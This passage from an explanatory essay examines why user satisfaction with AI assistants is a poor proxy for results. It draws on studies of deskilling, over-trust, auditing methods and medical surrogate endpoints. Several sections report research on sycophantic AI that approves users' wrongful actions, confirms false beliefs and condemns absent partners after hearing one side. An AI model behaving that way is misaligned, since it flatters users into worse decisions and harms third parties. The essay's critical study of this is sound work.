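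Nobody in the study was actually ill, so people may have taken less care than they would with their own symptoms. The models date from 2024. Newer ones would probably do better by themselves, but Bean and colleagues consider it unclear whether people using them would also do better. When they replaced the participants with language models playing patients, the simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, but their scores across the situations were unrelated to real people's scores. This is a reason to be cautious about any study in which a language model plays the user, including those where it rates its own satisfaction.

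### Longer explanations and agreement

An explanation can make people more confident in an answer without giving them a better reason to trust it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people a model's answers to exam and trivia questions and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. The models were right on only 50% to 63% of the questions chosen, and people generally overestimated their accuracy. In a second experiment, they varied the length of the explanations and how certain they sounded. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations. The model gave its answer before the explanation was written, so the extra length could not have made the answer more likely to be right.

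The study measured confidence in a single answer, which most participants lacked the expertise to check. Someone who knows the subject might find the longer explanation tedious. The result suggests that length will raise satisfaction mainly when users want a correct answer but cannot tell whether they have one. It is also a reason not to compare a talkative assistant with a terse one by asking users how much they believe each.

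Fluent writing may have a similar effect. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) describes research suggesting that instant, fluent answers remove the sense of difficulty that normally prompts people to check, especially when they are new to a subject. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) applies this to tutoring, where students may mistake a smooth explanation for their own understanding.

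People can also overrate work that AI has improved. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes two experiments in which 246 and 452 people answered logic questions like those on the American law school admission test. In the first, people using AI scored about 3 points above a baseline for people without it, but they overestimated their own scores by about 4 points. Weak performers usually overestimate themselves the most, but this pattern shrank or disappeared when people used AI.

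The measure here was how well people thought they had done. Someone satisfied with her score would have been right that the AI helped but wrong about how good the score was. That error would distort a comparison between working with AI and working alone only if people overrate themselves by a different amount when they work alone.

Agreement is more directly linked to satisfaction. Musicò, Fraboni and colleagues (2026), in *Satisfaction in human-DSS interaction is interactively modulated by broad DSS representations*, told 101 people that they would test four AI systems for everyday decisions. The systems were simulated. In one of the 40 scenarios, participants had to choose between breathable and waterproof shoes for a hot day of sightseeing in Rome with a thunderstorm forecast. The system then gave its choice, and participants learned which choice had prevailed and how the day had gone.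 They rated their satisfaction with the outcome from 0 to 100.

Ratings averaged 79.6 after good outcomes and 37.1 after bad ones. They averaged 68.6 when the system had agreed with the participant and 48.1 when it hadn't. Agreement raised ratings about half as much as a good outcome did, and by the same amount whether the outcome was good or bad. If these averages held in general, a system that always agreed and succeeded 40% of the time would get the same average rating as one that always disagreed and succeeded 88% of the time.

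That comparison probably overstates the effect of agreement alone. In every disagreement that Musicò and colleagues analysed, the system's choice prevailed, so participants may have minded being overruled more than being contradicted. A chatbot usually only gives advice, which the user can ignore. The scenarios also had no real consequences.

In another way, the experiment may understate the problem, because participants already knew how things had turned out and had no need to treat agreement as a clue to quality. Someone who rates an assistant at the end of a chat usually doesn't know the outcome yet. Her own opinion may be the best standard she has, so advice that matches it will seem correct as well as pleasant. Judging advice this way is reasonable if she has experience of similar work, but not if she knows little about the subject or the assistant agrees with whatever people tell it.

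### Tools that help but are less popular

Some changes that improve the work may lower users' ratings. In an early test, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos's *To Trust or to Think* (2021) examined designs that made people think before relying on an AI's advice, for example by having them decide before seeing the advice or by making them wait for it. These designs reduced people's tendency to follow wrong advice more than explaining the advice did, but the designs that reduced it most also got the least favourable ratings. People were rating the experience of using the tool, which is close to satisfaction.

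*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) concludes from earlier research that such prompts can help people assess AI advice more critically. It applies a related idea to learning, and reports that people who were given feedback on how they used an assistant then handed less of their thinking over to it. Learners could welcome or resent this change in behaviour.

Steyvers and colleagues found that people got better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the wording of the explanation matched the model's estimate of how likely it was to be right, which meant admitting uncertainty about doubtful answers. A company that chose the version users trusted most could reject this one, even though it helps users more.

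Musicò and colleagues' experiment suggests that later ratings would partly correct the error. On their averages, participants would rate a good outcome about 69 when the system had overruled their choice, and a bad outcome about 47 when it had followed their choice. People disliked being overruled, but once they knew the result, they still preferred the system that had been right. When a system overruled them and things went well, they also rated the outcome 8 points higher if that system had usually done well before.

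Low ratings don't show that a tool is helping. A forced pause may waste the user's time, and even a useful one takes effort, which her rating correctly reflects. To find out whether the pause is worth the effort, a company can give it to only some users and include questions with known answers for everyone. If the pause lowers satisfaction and people make just as many mistakes with it, the company should drop it.

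### When slower work may be worth it

Some of the satisfaction in these studies may not rest on a mistake. A developer may know that AI slows her down and use it anyway because the work is less tiring. Becker and colleagues found that 69% of the developers kept using Cursor after the trial, and doubted that misjudged speed was the only reason. One developer said that tasks felt like less effort with AI, although another noticed no difference. Yu and colleagues provide stronger support for this idea. The people they assigned to use AI reported less effort than those who worked alone (1.74 against 2.36), even though they saved almost no time.

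If ease is a real benefit, satisfaction will capture something that a time log misses. But people can value the ease and still misjudge how long the work took. To separate the two, an evaluator can randomly assign people to work with or without AI.

| What to look at | If ease is the benefit | If people have misjudged the speed |
|---|---|---|
| Effort, rated right after each task | Lower with AI | Much the same |
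| Why they say they like the AI | It is less tiring | It is faster |
| Which way they choose to work after seeing their own times | Still with AI | More often alone |
| How they are at the end of a day with AI | Less tired, or able to do more | Much the same |

The third row is the most informative because it shows what people want once they know how much time AI adds. If a developer sees that AI adds 23 minutes to a two-hour task and still chooses it, she evidently thinks the ease is worth at least 23 minutes. If she stops using it, her earlier satisfaction depended on misjudging its speed. The evaluator should give her averages over many tasks, since a few long tasks could mislead her again.

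Random assignment matters for the first row as well. When Yu and colleagues let people choose whether to use AI, those who used it reported slightly more effort than those who didn't (2.11 against 1.99). People may have turned to AI for tasks they already found difficult, so the difference doesn't show that AI made the tasks harder.

The choice also has to be hers. A freelancer who charges a fixed price trades 23 minutes of her own time for easier work. If an employer pays her by the hour, she still gets the easier work, but the employer pays for most of the extra time and so still needs to check the time log.

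## Learning, personal advice and effects on other people

An employer can use a time log to see how much time easier work takes. Other negative effects of working with an AI don't show up in the session, because they appear weeks later or affect someone who took no part in it. A programmer may be right that her code runs, and a man may be right that the message to his ex-partner is well written, but their ratings won't reflect these effects.

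### Working code and less learning

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, looked for such a drawback among 52 programmers who regularly used Python but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to finish two short tasks with Trio, as fast as they could. A randomly chosen half could use a chat assistant running on GPT-4o, which could write correct code for both tasks. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI. The approximate times and quiz scores below come from The Decoder's *AI coding tools hurt learning unless you ask why Anthropic study finds*.

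| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Finished the second task | 26 of 26 | 22 of 26 |
| Average time | About 23 minutes | About 25 minutes |
| Quiz score | About 50% | About 65% |
| How hard the tasks felt | Easier | Harder |
| Enjoyment | High | High |
| How much people felt they had learned | Less | More |

The difference in time was not statistically significant, but the 4.15-point difference in quiz scores was. That is 15% of the 27 possible points, although the paper reports it as 17%.

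Asking these programmers whether they had enjoyed the session would not have revealed that one group had learned less. Their own ratings of how much they had learned would have suggested it, but only when compared between the two groups, because a single programmer's rating doesn't show what she would have learned without the AI.

Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because it ran into more errors and had to fix them. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code. If this is right, users learn from some of the obstacles that frustrate them, so an assistant that removes every obstacle will improve their experience but reduce their learning.

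How people used the AI also seemed to matter a great deal. The researchers watched the screen recordings and sorted users into six groups.

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Kept asking it to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
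| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged 33%, while the 12 in the last three averaged 69%, about as well as people without AI. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own way of working, so those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or more able. Still, the table suggests that skipping the learning can save very little time. People who had the AI write everything finished 2.5 minutes sooner than those who asked only about concepts. A programmer who does this comes out ahead if she never needs Trio again, but loses time overall if she needs it next month and her lack of understanding delays her by more than 2.5 minutes. At the end of the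 session, she usually can't tell whether she will need it again.

Participants had little reason to learn, since they were paid a flat fee and told to hurry. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so it didn't measure how much either group would remember later. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be larger with AI agents that do more of the work from fewer instructions, though they didn't test any.

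Schoolchildren show a similar pattern. *An ODeL-based teacher professional development framework for teacher-facilitated human–AI collaboration* describes a field experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025) in which some high school mathematics students had unrestricted access to a tutor based on GPT-4. These students did better in practice sessions but worse afterwards, when they had to work without the tutor. A version with guardrails meant to protect learning largely avoided the harm. Practice marks can mislead here, as satisfaction can, because a school that looked only at those marks would have concluded that the unrestricted tutor was helping.

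### Whether learners can feel the difference

The best-known evidence that people misjudge their own learning comes from teaching without AI. Deslauriers and colleagues (2019) compared active physics classes, in which students worked on problems, with lectures. Students in active classes learn more effectively but think they learn less, as *Teaching Autonomic Cardiovascular Pharmacology to Medical Students* summarises the result. One plausible reason is that working on a problem exposes misunderstandings that a clear lecture leaves unnoticed.

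Other studies of active teaching show that students can feel they learn either less or more from it. In *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction*, 77% of students in classes with little group activity felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 67.5% in classes with a lot of it. But in *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, a randomised trial in which the same students had both kinds of class, students felt they learned more in the active ones. They also enjoyed those classes more, thought the instructor more effective and wanted all their courses taught that way. The study suggests that medical students, who already have a degree, may be better at judging their own learning. That fits the fourth condition for trusting satisfaction, since they have had years of exam results to check their own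 judgments against. This explanation remains a guess, because the subject matter was different too.

Students can also learn more without reporting higher satisfaction. Allen and Baughman (2016), in *Active Learning in Research Methods Classes Is Associated with Higher Knowledge*, randomly assigned tutorial groups either to take part in an experiment and analyse their own data or to hear about it and analyse data prepared in advance. The active groups showed more knowledge and confidence but were no more satisfied. With only 39 students, the study could easily have missed a modest difference in satisfaction. Together, these results mean that a tutor's ratings, high or low, are weak evidence of what its students have learned. They don't support a general rule that students dislike whatever teaches them best.

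Some people who work with AI notice that they are learning less. Most of the junior software developers interviewed for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) said that learning through AI tends to be shallower than learning by reading and by trial and error. One said that "sometimes it feels like, without AI, you wouldn't be doing so well". Engineers surveyed for *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) reported reading documentation less often, and learning fewer programming languages or learning them more superficially. People like these can be satisfied with an assistant while knowing roughly how much learning they give up by using it, which makes their satisfaction harder to dismiss.

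The loss may also matter less than it seems. *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* points out that engineers now break problems into parts less often, but nobody knows whether someone directing an AI still needs that skill. It could be just as unclear whether they need to know the details of a library. Shen and Tamkin tried to allow for this by leaving code writing out of their quiz. They tested whether people could read code, find faults in it and understand the ideas behind it, because people need those abilities to check an AI's code.

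### Advice that takes the user's side

Someone who asks for advice about a quarrel usually wants both to feel better and to act well, but a reply can make them feel better while leading them to act less well. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often 11 AI models approved of what users had done or planned to do, then tested how such approval affects people.

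The researchers' main figure is that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, which is evidently a gap in percentage points. On general requests for advice, people approved 39% of the time and the average model about 87%. The Decoder reports that individual models were 38 to 55 points above the human rate. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. They chose only posts where the forum had decided the writer was in the wrong, and the models took the writer's side in 51% of them.

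The 87% covers only replies that clearly approved or disapproved. For a typical model, that was 885 of the 3,027 requests. Most replies were neutral or took no explicit position. The result also depends on which people the AI is compared with, since strangers on a forum are probably harsher than a friend would be. In July, *Science* published *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter by Shaoshuai Meng about the study. In their reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng and colleagues agreed that any single human baseline is imperfect, because people use AI as an adviser, a neutral outsider, an editor and an assistant, and expect different amounts of agreement from each.

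The experiments depend less on that baseline. In two of them, 1,605 people imagined being the person at fault in one of the forum's disputes and read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or explained why it was wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with an AI over eight rounds of chat. The table shows how much higher or lower people's answers were after the approving AI. The figures for quality, future use and trust come from the October 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, which covers the first and third experiments. Trust was rated from 0 to 7 and everything else from 1 to 7.

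| What people rated | Imagined dispute | Their own dispute |
|---|---|---|
| How far they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise, put things right or change | −1.34 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the AI's replies | +0.64 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using it again for similar questions | +0.83 | +0.61 |
| Trust in its competence | +0.47 | +0.43 |

The quality rating is the closest measure of satisfaction here, and it rose while people became less willing to make amends. A company choosing between these two AIs by ratings, or by how many users came back, would have picked the approving one.

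It is less certain how much harm this shows. In the imagined disputes, most people agreed that the character had behaved badly, but the participants had nothing at stake. The real conflicts mattered to them, but nobody had established who was right, and the researchers deliberately chose ambiguous ones. The researchers also told one AI to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and justified, and the other to treat it as unreasonable and unjustified. The second AI was no more balanced than the first, and it may have made some people blame themselves for things that weren't their fault. The live experiment therefore can't show how an approving AI compares with a fair adviser. It does show that people thought more highly of an AI that took their side, when neither AI had based its view on the facts.

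The study also measured what people intended straight after reading or chatting. It didn't follow them to see who apologised.

Users seem to have had trouble noticing the bias. Cheng and colleagues found that people called the AI objective or fair about equally often whether it approved or disapproved. One reason may be that approval can read like analysis. In an example from Stanford's account of the research (2026), a user had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed. The model said that his actions, "while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire" to understand the relationship. Making the reply sound warm or mechanical did not significantly affect how right people felt, and neither did telling them that a person had written it.

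In the live chats, the approving AI was also less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. This makes the problem harder for the user to correct, because she would have to think of what the advice left out to see that it was one-sided.

### Approval in real conversations

Experiments can't show how often this happens in ordinary use. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked at about 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025 on Claude.ai, the chat service of Anthropic, where two of the four researchers worked. They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't really her own or her actions don't fit her values. A transcript rarely reveals someone's values, so they mostly measured *disempowerment potential*, meaning that a conversation could have this effect.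 It comes in three forms:

- Distorted beliefs: the AI confirms a user's suspicion that her relatives and the government are spying on her.
- Distorted value judgements: a user lets the AI decide whether her partner is a bad person.
- Distorted actions: a user has the AI write every message to someone he is dating and sends them unchanged.

Severe cases were rare. The most common form, distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations (about one in 1,300), and the other two each appeared in more than one in 10,000. But about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software. The average over all conversations is therefore a poor estimate of the risk to someone asking whether to leave her husband.

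A language model did the rating, and its ratings were within one level of human raters' ratings on a four-level scale more than 95% of the time. This is a loose standard because one level can separate "mild" from "moderate". Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise.

To see how users rated such conversations, the researchers used a different sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The table compares the share of thumbs-up with the sample average. The last column covers conversations with signs that the harm had actually occurred.

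| What may be distorted | Moderate or severe potential | Signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgements | Above average | Well below average |
| Actions | Above average | Well below average |

The transcripts suggest why potential harm was associated with user approval. Users mostly asked the AI to tell them whether they were right, what their partner was really like or what to write next, and it did, often emphatically. Many replied with something like "perfect". Nothing had gone wrong yet, so the rating reflected relief at having an answer. The AI's tendency to give such answers may partly come from training on people's ratings.

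The pattern held within each subject area, so it isn't just a result of people rating conversations about relationships more generously. But nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply to the same question, and people who give a thumbs up or down may differ from those who don't.

The low approval in the last column shows that some users regretted following the AI's advice, but not what share of them did. Some people who had sent messages the AI wrote for them came back to say "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their own intuition. The low approval is also partly a result of how the researchers identified cases. They often recognised distorted actions and value judgements by expressions of regret, and someone who expresses regret is unlikely to click thumbs-up. The column doesn't count users who acted on the advice and were content, or who regretted it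 and never mentioned it.

Signs of distorted belief don't depend on regret, because acting on a false belief is enough. Some of these users cancelled subscriptions, ended relationships or confronted people they thought were conspiring against them, and some lost money or damaged their health. Most still believed what the AI had confirmed, and their approval stayed above average. Asking people again after they have seen the consequences will identify a message that led to a row, but not a delusion, because someone who believes that her family is plotting against her will take their alarm as further proof.

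### What other people pay

The family in that example gave no rating, and neither did the girlfriend who spent two years believing her partner had no job, or anyone waiting for an apology from the participants in the experiments. In Sharma and colleagues' data, the beliefs most often at risk of distortion were about what other people think and feel. The AI had usually heard only one side, and in severe cases it called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" on that basis. The user may feel better understood even though someone else loses a relationship without learning why.

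At work, the burden often falls on whoever has to use or check the output, like the twelve colleagues who had to read the manager's six-page memo. If a programmer delegates code she doesn't understand, a reviewer has to find the faults she can't.

Colleagues can also save time, in which case the user's rating understates the benefit. In 12 of the 13 accounts in *Verification-Conditioned Use*, junior developers no longer needed to ask senior colleagues which library to use or how to write a particular instruction, because the AI told them. They still asked about business rules and design. No one's rating of the assistant includes the time the senior developers saved, or the extra work of reviewers.

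An employer who wants to know which effect is larger has to ask the people who receive the work. It is best to sample pieces made with and without AI and ask how long each took to use or correct, without saying which used AI, since people may judge a memo more harshly if they think a machine wrote it. Recipients are good judges of time and clarity, but they can miss an error as easily as the author did. It also matters who commissions the survey, because a firm that sells training in careful AI use gains from a high estimate of the losses from bad AI work, while a firm that sells the AI gains from a low one.

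### Whether to overrule a satisfied user

All of this gives an evaluator reasons to mark down an assistant that its users like. A user could fairly object that she is an adult, that she wanted working code rather than a lesson, and that she wanted sympathy when she complained about her sister. If she is content with what she got, an evaluator who says the session failed seems to be replacing her values with his own. This charge of paternalism is serious because people who study AI may well care more about learning or apologies than most users do.

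Sharma and colleagues accept much of this. They hold that people have to discover their values for themselves, and that an AI that substitutes its own values, however well meant, risks disempowering them. They don't count every lost skill as a harm. Under their definition, someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS is no worse off. They also don't think deferring to someone is always a problem, and they acknowledge that the high approval may partly reflect a lasting wish to defer.

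An evaluator can answer the charge by appealing to the user's own judgement at another time, or with more information. The man who told the AI "it wasn't me" was overruling his earlier judgement. An evaluator who counts that conversation as a failure is siding with the man's later judgement, which he made when he knew more about what the message would do.

This works well for the programmer who delegated everything. Suppose she sees her quiz score next to those of people who asked more questions. If she doesn't mind because she will never use the library again, her satisfaction rating should stand. If she is dismayed because she starts a job next week that depends on it, her first rating was based on a false belief about what she had learned. The evaluator doesn't have to decide how much learning is worth in either case.

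A school student's case is different, mainly because of the purpose of the exercise rather than her age. Practice is meant to prepare her for work she will do alone, and she usually knows this. Her teacher can say that a tutor that supplies answers has failed at that purpose without claiming to know what makes her life go well. Whether the school should remove the unrestricted tutor is a separate question, because removing it interferes with people who want it, while deciding that their ratings are a poor measure does not. An adult studying for pleasure could reasonably ask for the version without guardrails, even if an evaluator is right that she will learn less from it.

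Later judgement isn't always better, though. A man who sends an honest message and gets blocked may regret it, although he would have been proud of the same message if the reply had been kind. His regret then reflects the response he got more than the advice. The users who acted on false beliefs approved of their actions when they looked back. They lacked accurate information, and more time with the AI had made that worse. Their later judgement deserves little weight because the conversation they were judging helped to produce it.

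Here an evaluator needs a standard other than the user's view, whether the user gives that view now or later. Questions of fact have one, because whether a neighbour is running a surveillance operation doesn't depend on what the user values. There is no such standard for whether to forgive the neighbour for playing loud music. Many of the hardest cases mix the two kinds of question. Whether a partner is "abusive" depends on what he did and on what the user is willing to accept, and an AI that judges after hearing one account does so before it knows either.

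People in acute crisis are an exception to much of this. Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability in about one in 300 conversations, and think that immediate safety should come first for people in crisis, even before their independence. A suicidal person may resent being urged to call someone, so a low rating from them would be weak evidence that the AI did the wrong thing.

The charge of paternalism is much weaker when someone else bears the harm. It rests on a person's right to run her own life, and that right doesn't cover harm to a sister who never gets an apology. The user's satisfaction is enough to judge whether the conversation comforted her. To judge whether the advice about the quarrel was good, an evaluator would also need the sister's account, and she could be wrong too. In the forum posts, thousands of strangers stood in for the other party, but they too had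 read only what one person chose to write.

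## Testing satisfaction against results

An evaluator who doubts users' ratings can measure how far they differ from results by auditing a sample of the work. Someone who can judge the results without relying on users' opinions checks the sample, and the evaluator compares those verdicts with the ratings. For an assistant that helps tenants recover their deposits, a housing lawyer could read the letters and look up the rules they cite.

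The procedure has six steps:

1. Name the result that matters before collecting any data. "A good letter" is too vague. "The letter cites the right rule and deadline, and claims no more than the landlord owes" is something two lawyers could check separately.
2. Collect ratings from a random sample of sessions, with the same question and the same timing for every version of the assistant.
3. Audit a random sample of the satisfied sessions and another of the dissatisfied ones, without telling the auditor the rating or the version.
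4. Estimate success across all sessions. If *s* is the share of users who are satisfied, *a* the success rate in audits of satisfied sessions and *d* the rate in audits of dissatisfied ones, then success = *sa* + (1 − *s*)*d*.
5. Repeat this for each kind of task and each new version.
6. Ask some users again once they know the consequences.

Sessions that seem to have satisfied the user are worth auditing, because many users don't complain when work fails. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, had Claude Opus 4.6 label 100,000 conversations that people had with ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024. It marked 62,557 as failures, and in 79% of those the user gave no overt sign of a problem. Among failed conversations where the user wrote more than once, the figure was 50%. These figures are rough, because the researchers checked the labels mainly by whether two language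 models agreed. The most common label was for conversations that broke off abruptly, but a user may also stop because she has what she needs. The data included no user ratings, and both researchers work for a company in this field. Still, an evaluator who reads only complaints would probably miss a large share of the failures.

### A version that users prefer and that works less well

Suppose the tenants' assistant has two versions, each with 10,000 users who all rate their sessions. The numbers are invented.

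| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users | 8,000 | 8,800 |
| Success rate in audits of satisfied sessions | 70% | 60% |
| Success rate in audits of dissatisfied sessions | 40% | 40% |
| Estimated success, all sessions | 64% | 57.6% |
| Satisfied users whose letters failed | 2,400 | 3,520 |

For version A, the estimated success rate is 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 40% = 64%. For version B, it is 0.88 × 60% + 0.12 × 40% = 57.6%. From A to B, satisfaction rises by 8 percentage points while estimated success falls by 6.4. This might happen if version B wrote more confidently but checked the law less.

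Within each version, satisfied users got better letters than dissatisfied ones, so a company that had audited only version A could reasonably conclude that its ratings were a reliable measure of success. If it then applied version A's audit results to version B's ratings, it would predict a success rate of 66.4%, a small improvement over version A. It would have to audit version B too to discover that the success rate had fallen.

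The same totals could also arise if the assistant hadn't got worse. Suppose both versions succeed with 80% of routine letters and 40% of disputed ones. If 60% of version A's users have routine cases but only 44% of version B's do, version A succeeds 64% of the time and version B 57.6%. The evaluator therefore needs separate estimates for each kind of task. She should also assign users to versions at random where she can, because cases may differ in ways she hasn't thought to record.

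### How many sessions to audit

The two estimates come from samples, so the difference between them is uncertain. With *n* audits in each of the four groups (satisfied and dissatisfied users of each version), each version contributes

variance = [*s*²*a*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *s*)²*d*(1 − *d*)] / *n*

The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the two variances. Error in the ratings is negligible here because there are so many of them. The last column of the table gives the chance that an audit of that size would detect a true fall of 6.4 points, using the usual 95% standard.

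| Audits per group | Total audits | Standard error | 95% interval around a fall of 6.4 points | Chance of detecting the fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 400 | 5.8 points | −17.7 to +4.9 | 20% |
| 400 | 1,600 | 2.9 points | −12.1 to −0.7 | 60% |
| 640 | 2,560 | 2.3 points | −10.9 to −1.9 | 80% |

A company with 400 audits would therefore probably miss the fall, but it could easily see that satisfied users of version A got better letters than dissatisfied ones, because that gap is 30 points with a standard error of only 6.7. The same number of audits can be enough to show that ratings are related to success but far too few to show which version is better.

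The evaluator can get a more precise result from the same number of audits by checking mostly satisfied sessions, which make up over four-fifths of the total. With 1,600 audits, checking five satisfied sessions for every dissatisfied one lowers the standard error from 2.9 points to 2.4. But it also gives a less precise estimate of how well ratings separate good work from bad within each version.

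### What medicine learned from misleading proxies

Drug researchers have the same problem. Waiting to see whether patients live longer can take years, so they often measure something that changes sooner, such as blood pressure or tumour size. When such a measure stands in for the outcome that matters to patients, they call it a surrogate endpoint.

People who have irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, and the drugs encainide and flecainide suppress those heartbeats. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) describes a study that tested whether suppressing them improved survival. The drugs reduced survival; Journal Watch (1991) reports that after an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo (3.5%). *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* uses such a drug as its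 example of the "surrogate paradox", in which a treatment improves a proxy associated with better outcomes but makes the outcome itself worse.

In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice set out what a proxy would have to do to avoid this, and Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, explain his criteria. The proxy has to predict the outcome. It also has to capture the whole effect of the treatment, so that once a doctor knows a patient's proxy value, knowing which treatment she received doesn't improve the prediction of how she will fare. For AI, this means that a session with a given rating should be equally likely to succeed whichever version produced it:

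P(success | rating, version) = P(success | rating)

The tenants' assistant fails this test because satisfied users' letters succeed 70% of the time with version A and 60% with version B. Few proxies could pass the test exactly. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls it a very high and probably unrealistic standard.

Statisticians have since developed a more practical test, which uses the results of many trials to check whether the treatments that improve a proxy most also help patients most. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) describes a proxy that failed this test: whether drug treatment before surgery had made a patient's breast cancer disappear by the time surgeons operated. In 12 trials with 11,955 patients, those whose cancer had disappeared had less than half the rate of later relapse or death of the other patients (a hazard ratio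 of 0.44). Yet a treatment's effect on how often the cancer disappeared accounted for only 3% of the variation in its effect on later relapse or death (95% confidence interval 0% to 25%). Survival without a relapse did far better as a proxy for overall survival. In eight trials of a different kind of breast cancer treatment, the effect on survival without a relapse accounted for 85% of the variation in the effect on overall survival.

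Buyse and colleagues give three reasons why a proxy can work for individuals but not for treatments, and all of them could apply to an AI assistant:

- The treatment affects the outcome by another route. A new version might explain its letters more clearly, which pleases tenants, while also getting more deadlines wrong.
- Something else affects both the proxy and the outcome. Tenants with simple cases tend to be happy with their letters and to win, so satisfaction and success go together even if the assistant's quality affects neither.
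- People act on the proxy. A dissatisfied tenant might take her letter to an advice centre, which corrects it. A version that annoyed more people could then do no worse in the end, because more of them sought help.

A proxy can also stop working. In advanced bowel cancer, a treatment's effect on how long patients went without the disease getting worse once accounted for 98% of the variation in its effect on survival, but a later analysis of 22 trials put the figure at 46%. Buyse and colleagues suggest that the link may have weakened because patients had more access to effective treatments after the disease worsened. Similarly, user ratings that tracked success with last year's assistant may stop tracking it when a new version makes different mistakes or users start checking its work with another AI.

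A company that has audited many changes to its assistant can treat each one as a small trial and plot how much success rose or fell against how much satisfaction did. It can then estimate what Weir and Taylor call the surrogate threshold effect, which here is the smallest rise in satisfaction that would let the company conclude that success rose too. For example, it might find that satisfaction has to rise by 10 points before it can be confident that success rose at all. With only three or four past changes to compare, though, this estimate would be little better than a guess.

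### Who can audit

An auditor needs the relevant expertise and access to whatever the result depends on. A lawyer who reads only the chat can't tell that a tenant forgot to mention a second deposit. The auditor should also know what the user was trying to do, or she may mark down a letter as weak when the user meant it to be mild. Having two people audit some of the same sessions shows how much the verdict depends on the auditor. If two lawyers often disagree, the definition of success needs more work.

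Experts can assess advice even when there is no single correct answer. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), expert raters compared four pieces of advice on everyday well-being, some from people and some from AI, with the sources hidden and the order randomised. They rated how far they agreed with six statements about each piece and ranked the four. The researchers also asked them to imagine the person following the advice consistently for the next few months. This directs the experts' attention to consequences, but they are still predicting them, so it is best to check their predictions in a few cases against what happened.

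A language model can audit far more sessions than a lawyer can, but its errors distort the totals. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how. Let *q*₁ be the share of successes that the model recognises and *q*₀ the share of failures that it recognises. Then

reported success = *q*₁ × true success + (1 − *q*₀) × (1 − true success)

Suppose the model recognises 90% of successes and 70% of failures. It would report 68.4% for version A and 64.6% for version B, which shrinks the fall from 6.4 points to 3.8. An evaluator who knows the model's error rates can reverse the distortion:

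true success = (reported success + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)

She can estimate those error rates by having people audit some of the same sessions, but she may need many audits. Lee and colleagues mention a case where about 200 human-checked answers are enough for a confidence interval less than 10 points wide. In that case the model calls only 30% of answers correct, and because it accepts 30% of wrong answers, this implies that almost none are correct. For a true success rate of 64%, their formula requires about 550 checked answers. If the evaluator ignored the model and averaged the verdicts from 550 human audits, her interval would be about 8 points wide. A model with that error rate is therefore hardly worth using this way.

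The evaluator also has to check the model separately on each version. Suppose version B's confident prose misleads users and also causes the model to miss failures, so that the model detects only 50% of them. If the evaluator corrects B's score with the error rates she measured on A, she will estimate B's success rate at 72%, when it is actually 57.6%.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this kind of error in real data. Two language models marked biology answers by two others, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but when Fiedler corrected both models' scores with the same error rates, it appeared to be 33 points worse with one marker and 22 points worse with the other. Both confidence intervals excluded zero. The markers were much worse at assessing Gemma's answers than Qwen's. In mathematics, where the two models were almost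 tied and the markers' error rates seemed similar, the shared correction still wrongly put one model ahead.

Another method gave better results. It starts with the success rate from human audits of one version, then adjusts it by part of the difference between the marker's average verdict on all the answers and its average on the audited ones. The adjustment is smaller when the marker is less reliable. In Fiedler's mathematics data, this method came close to the truth. In biology, it identified the better model but estimated the gap at about three times its true size.

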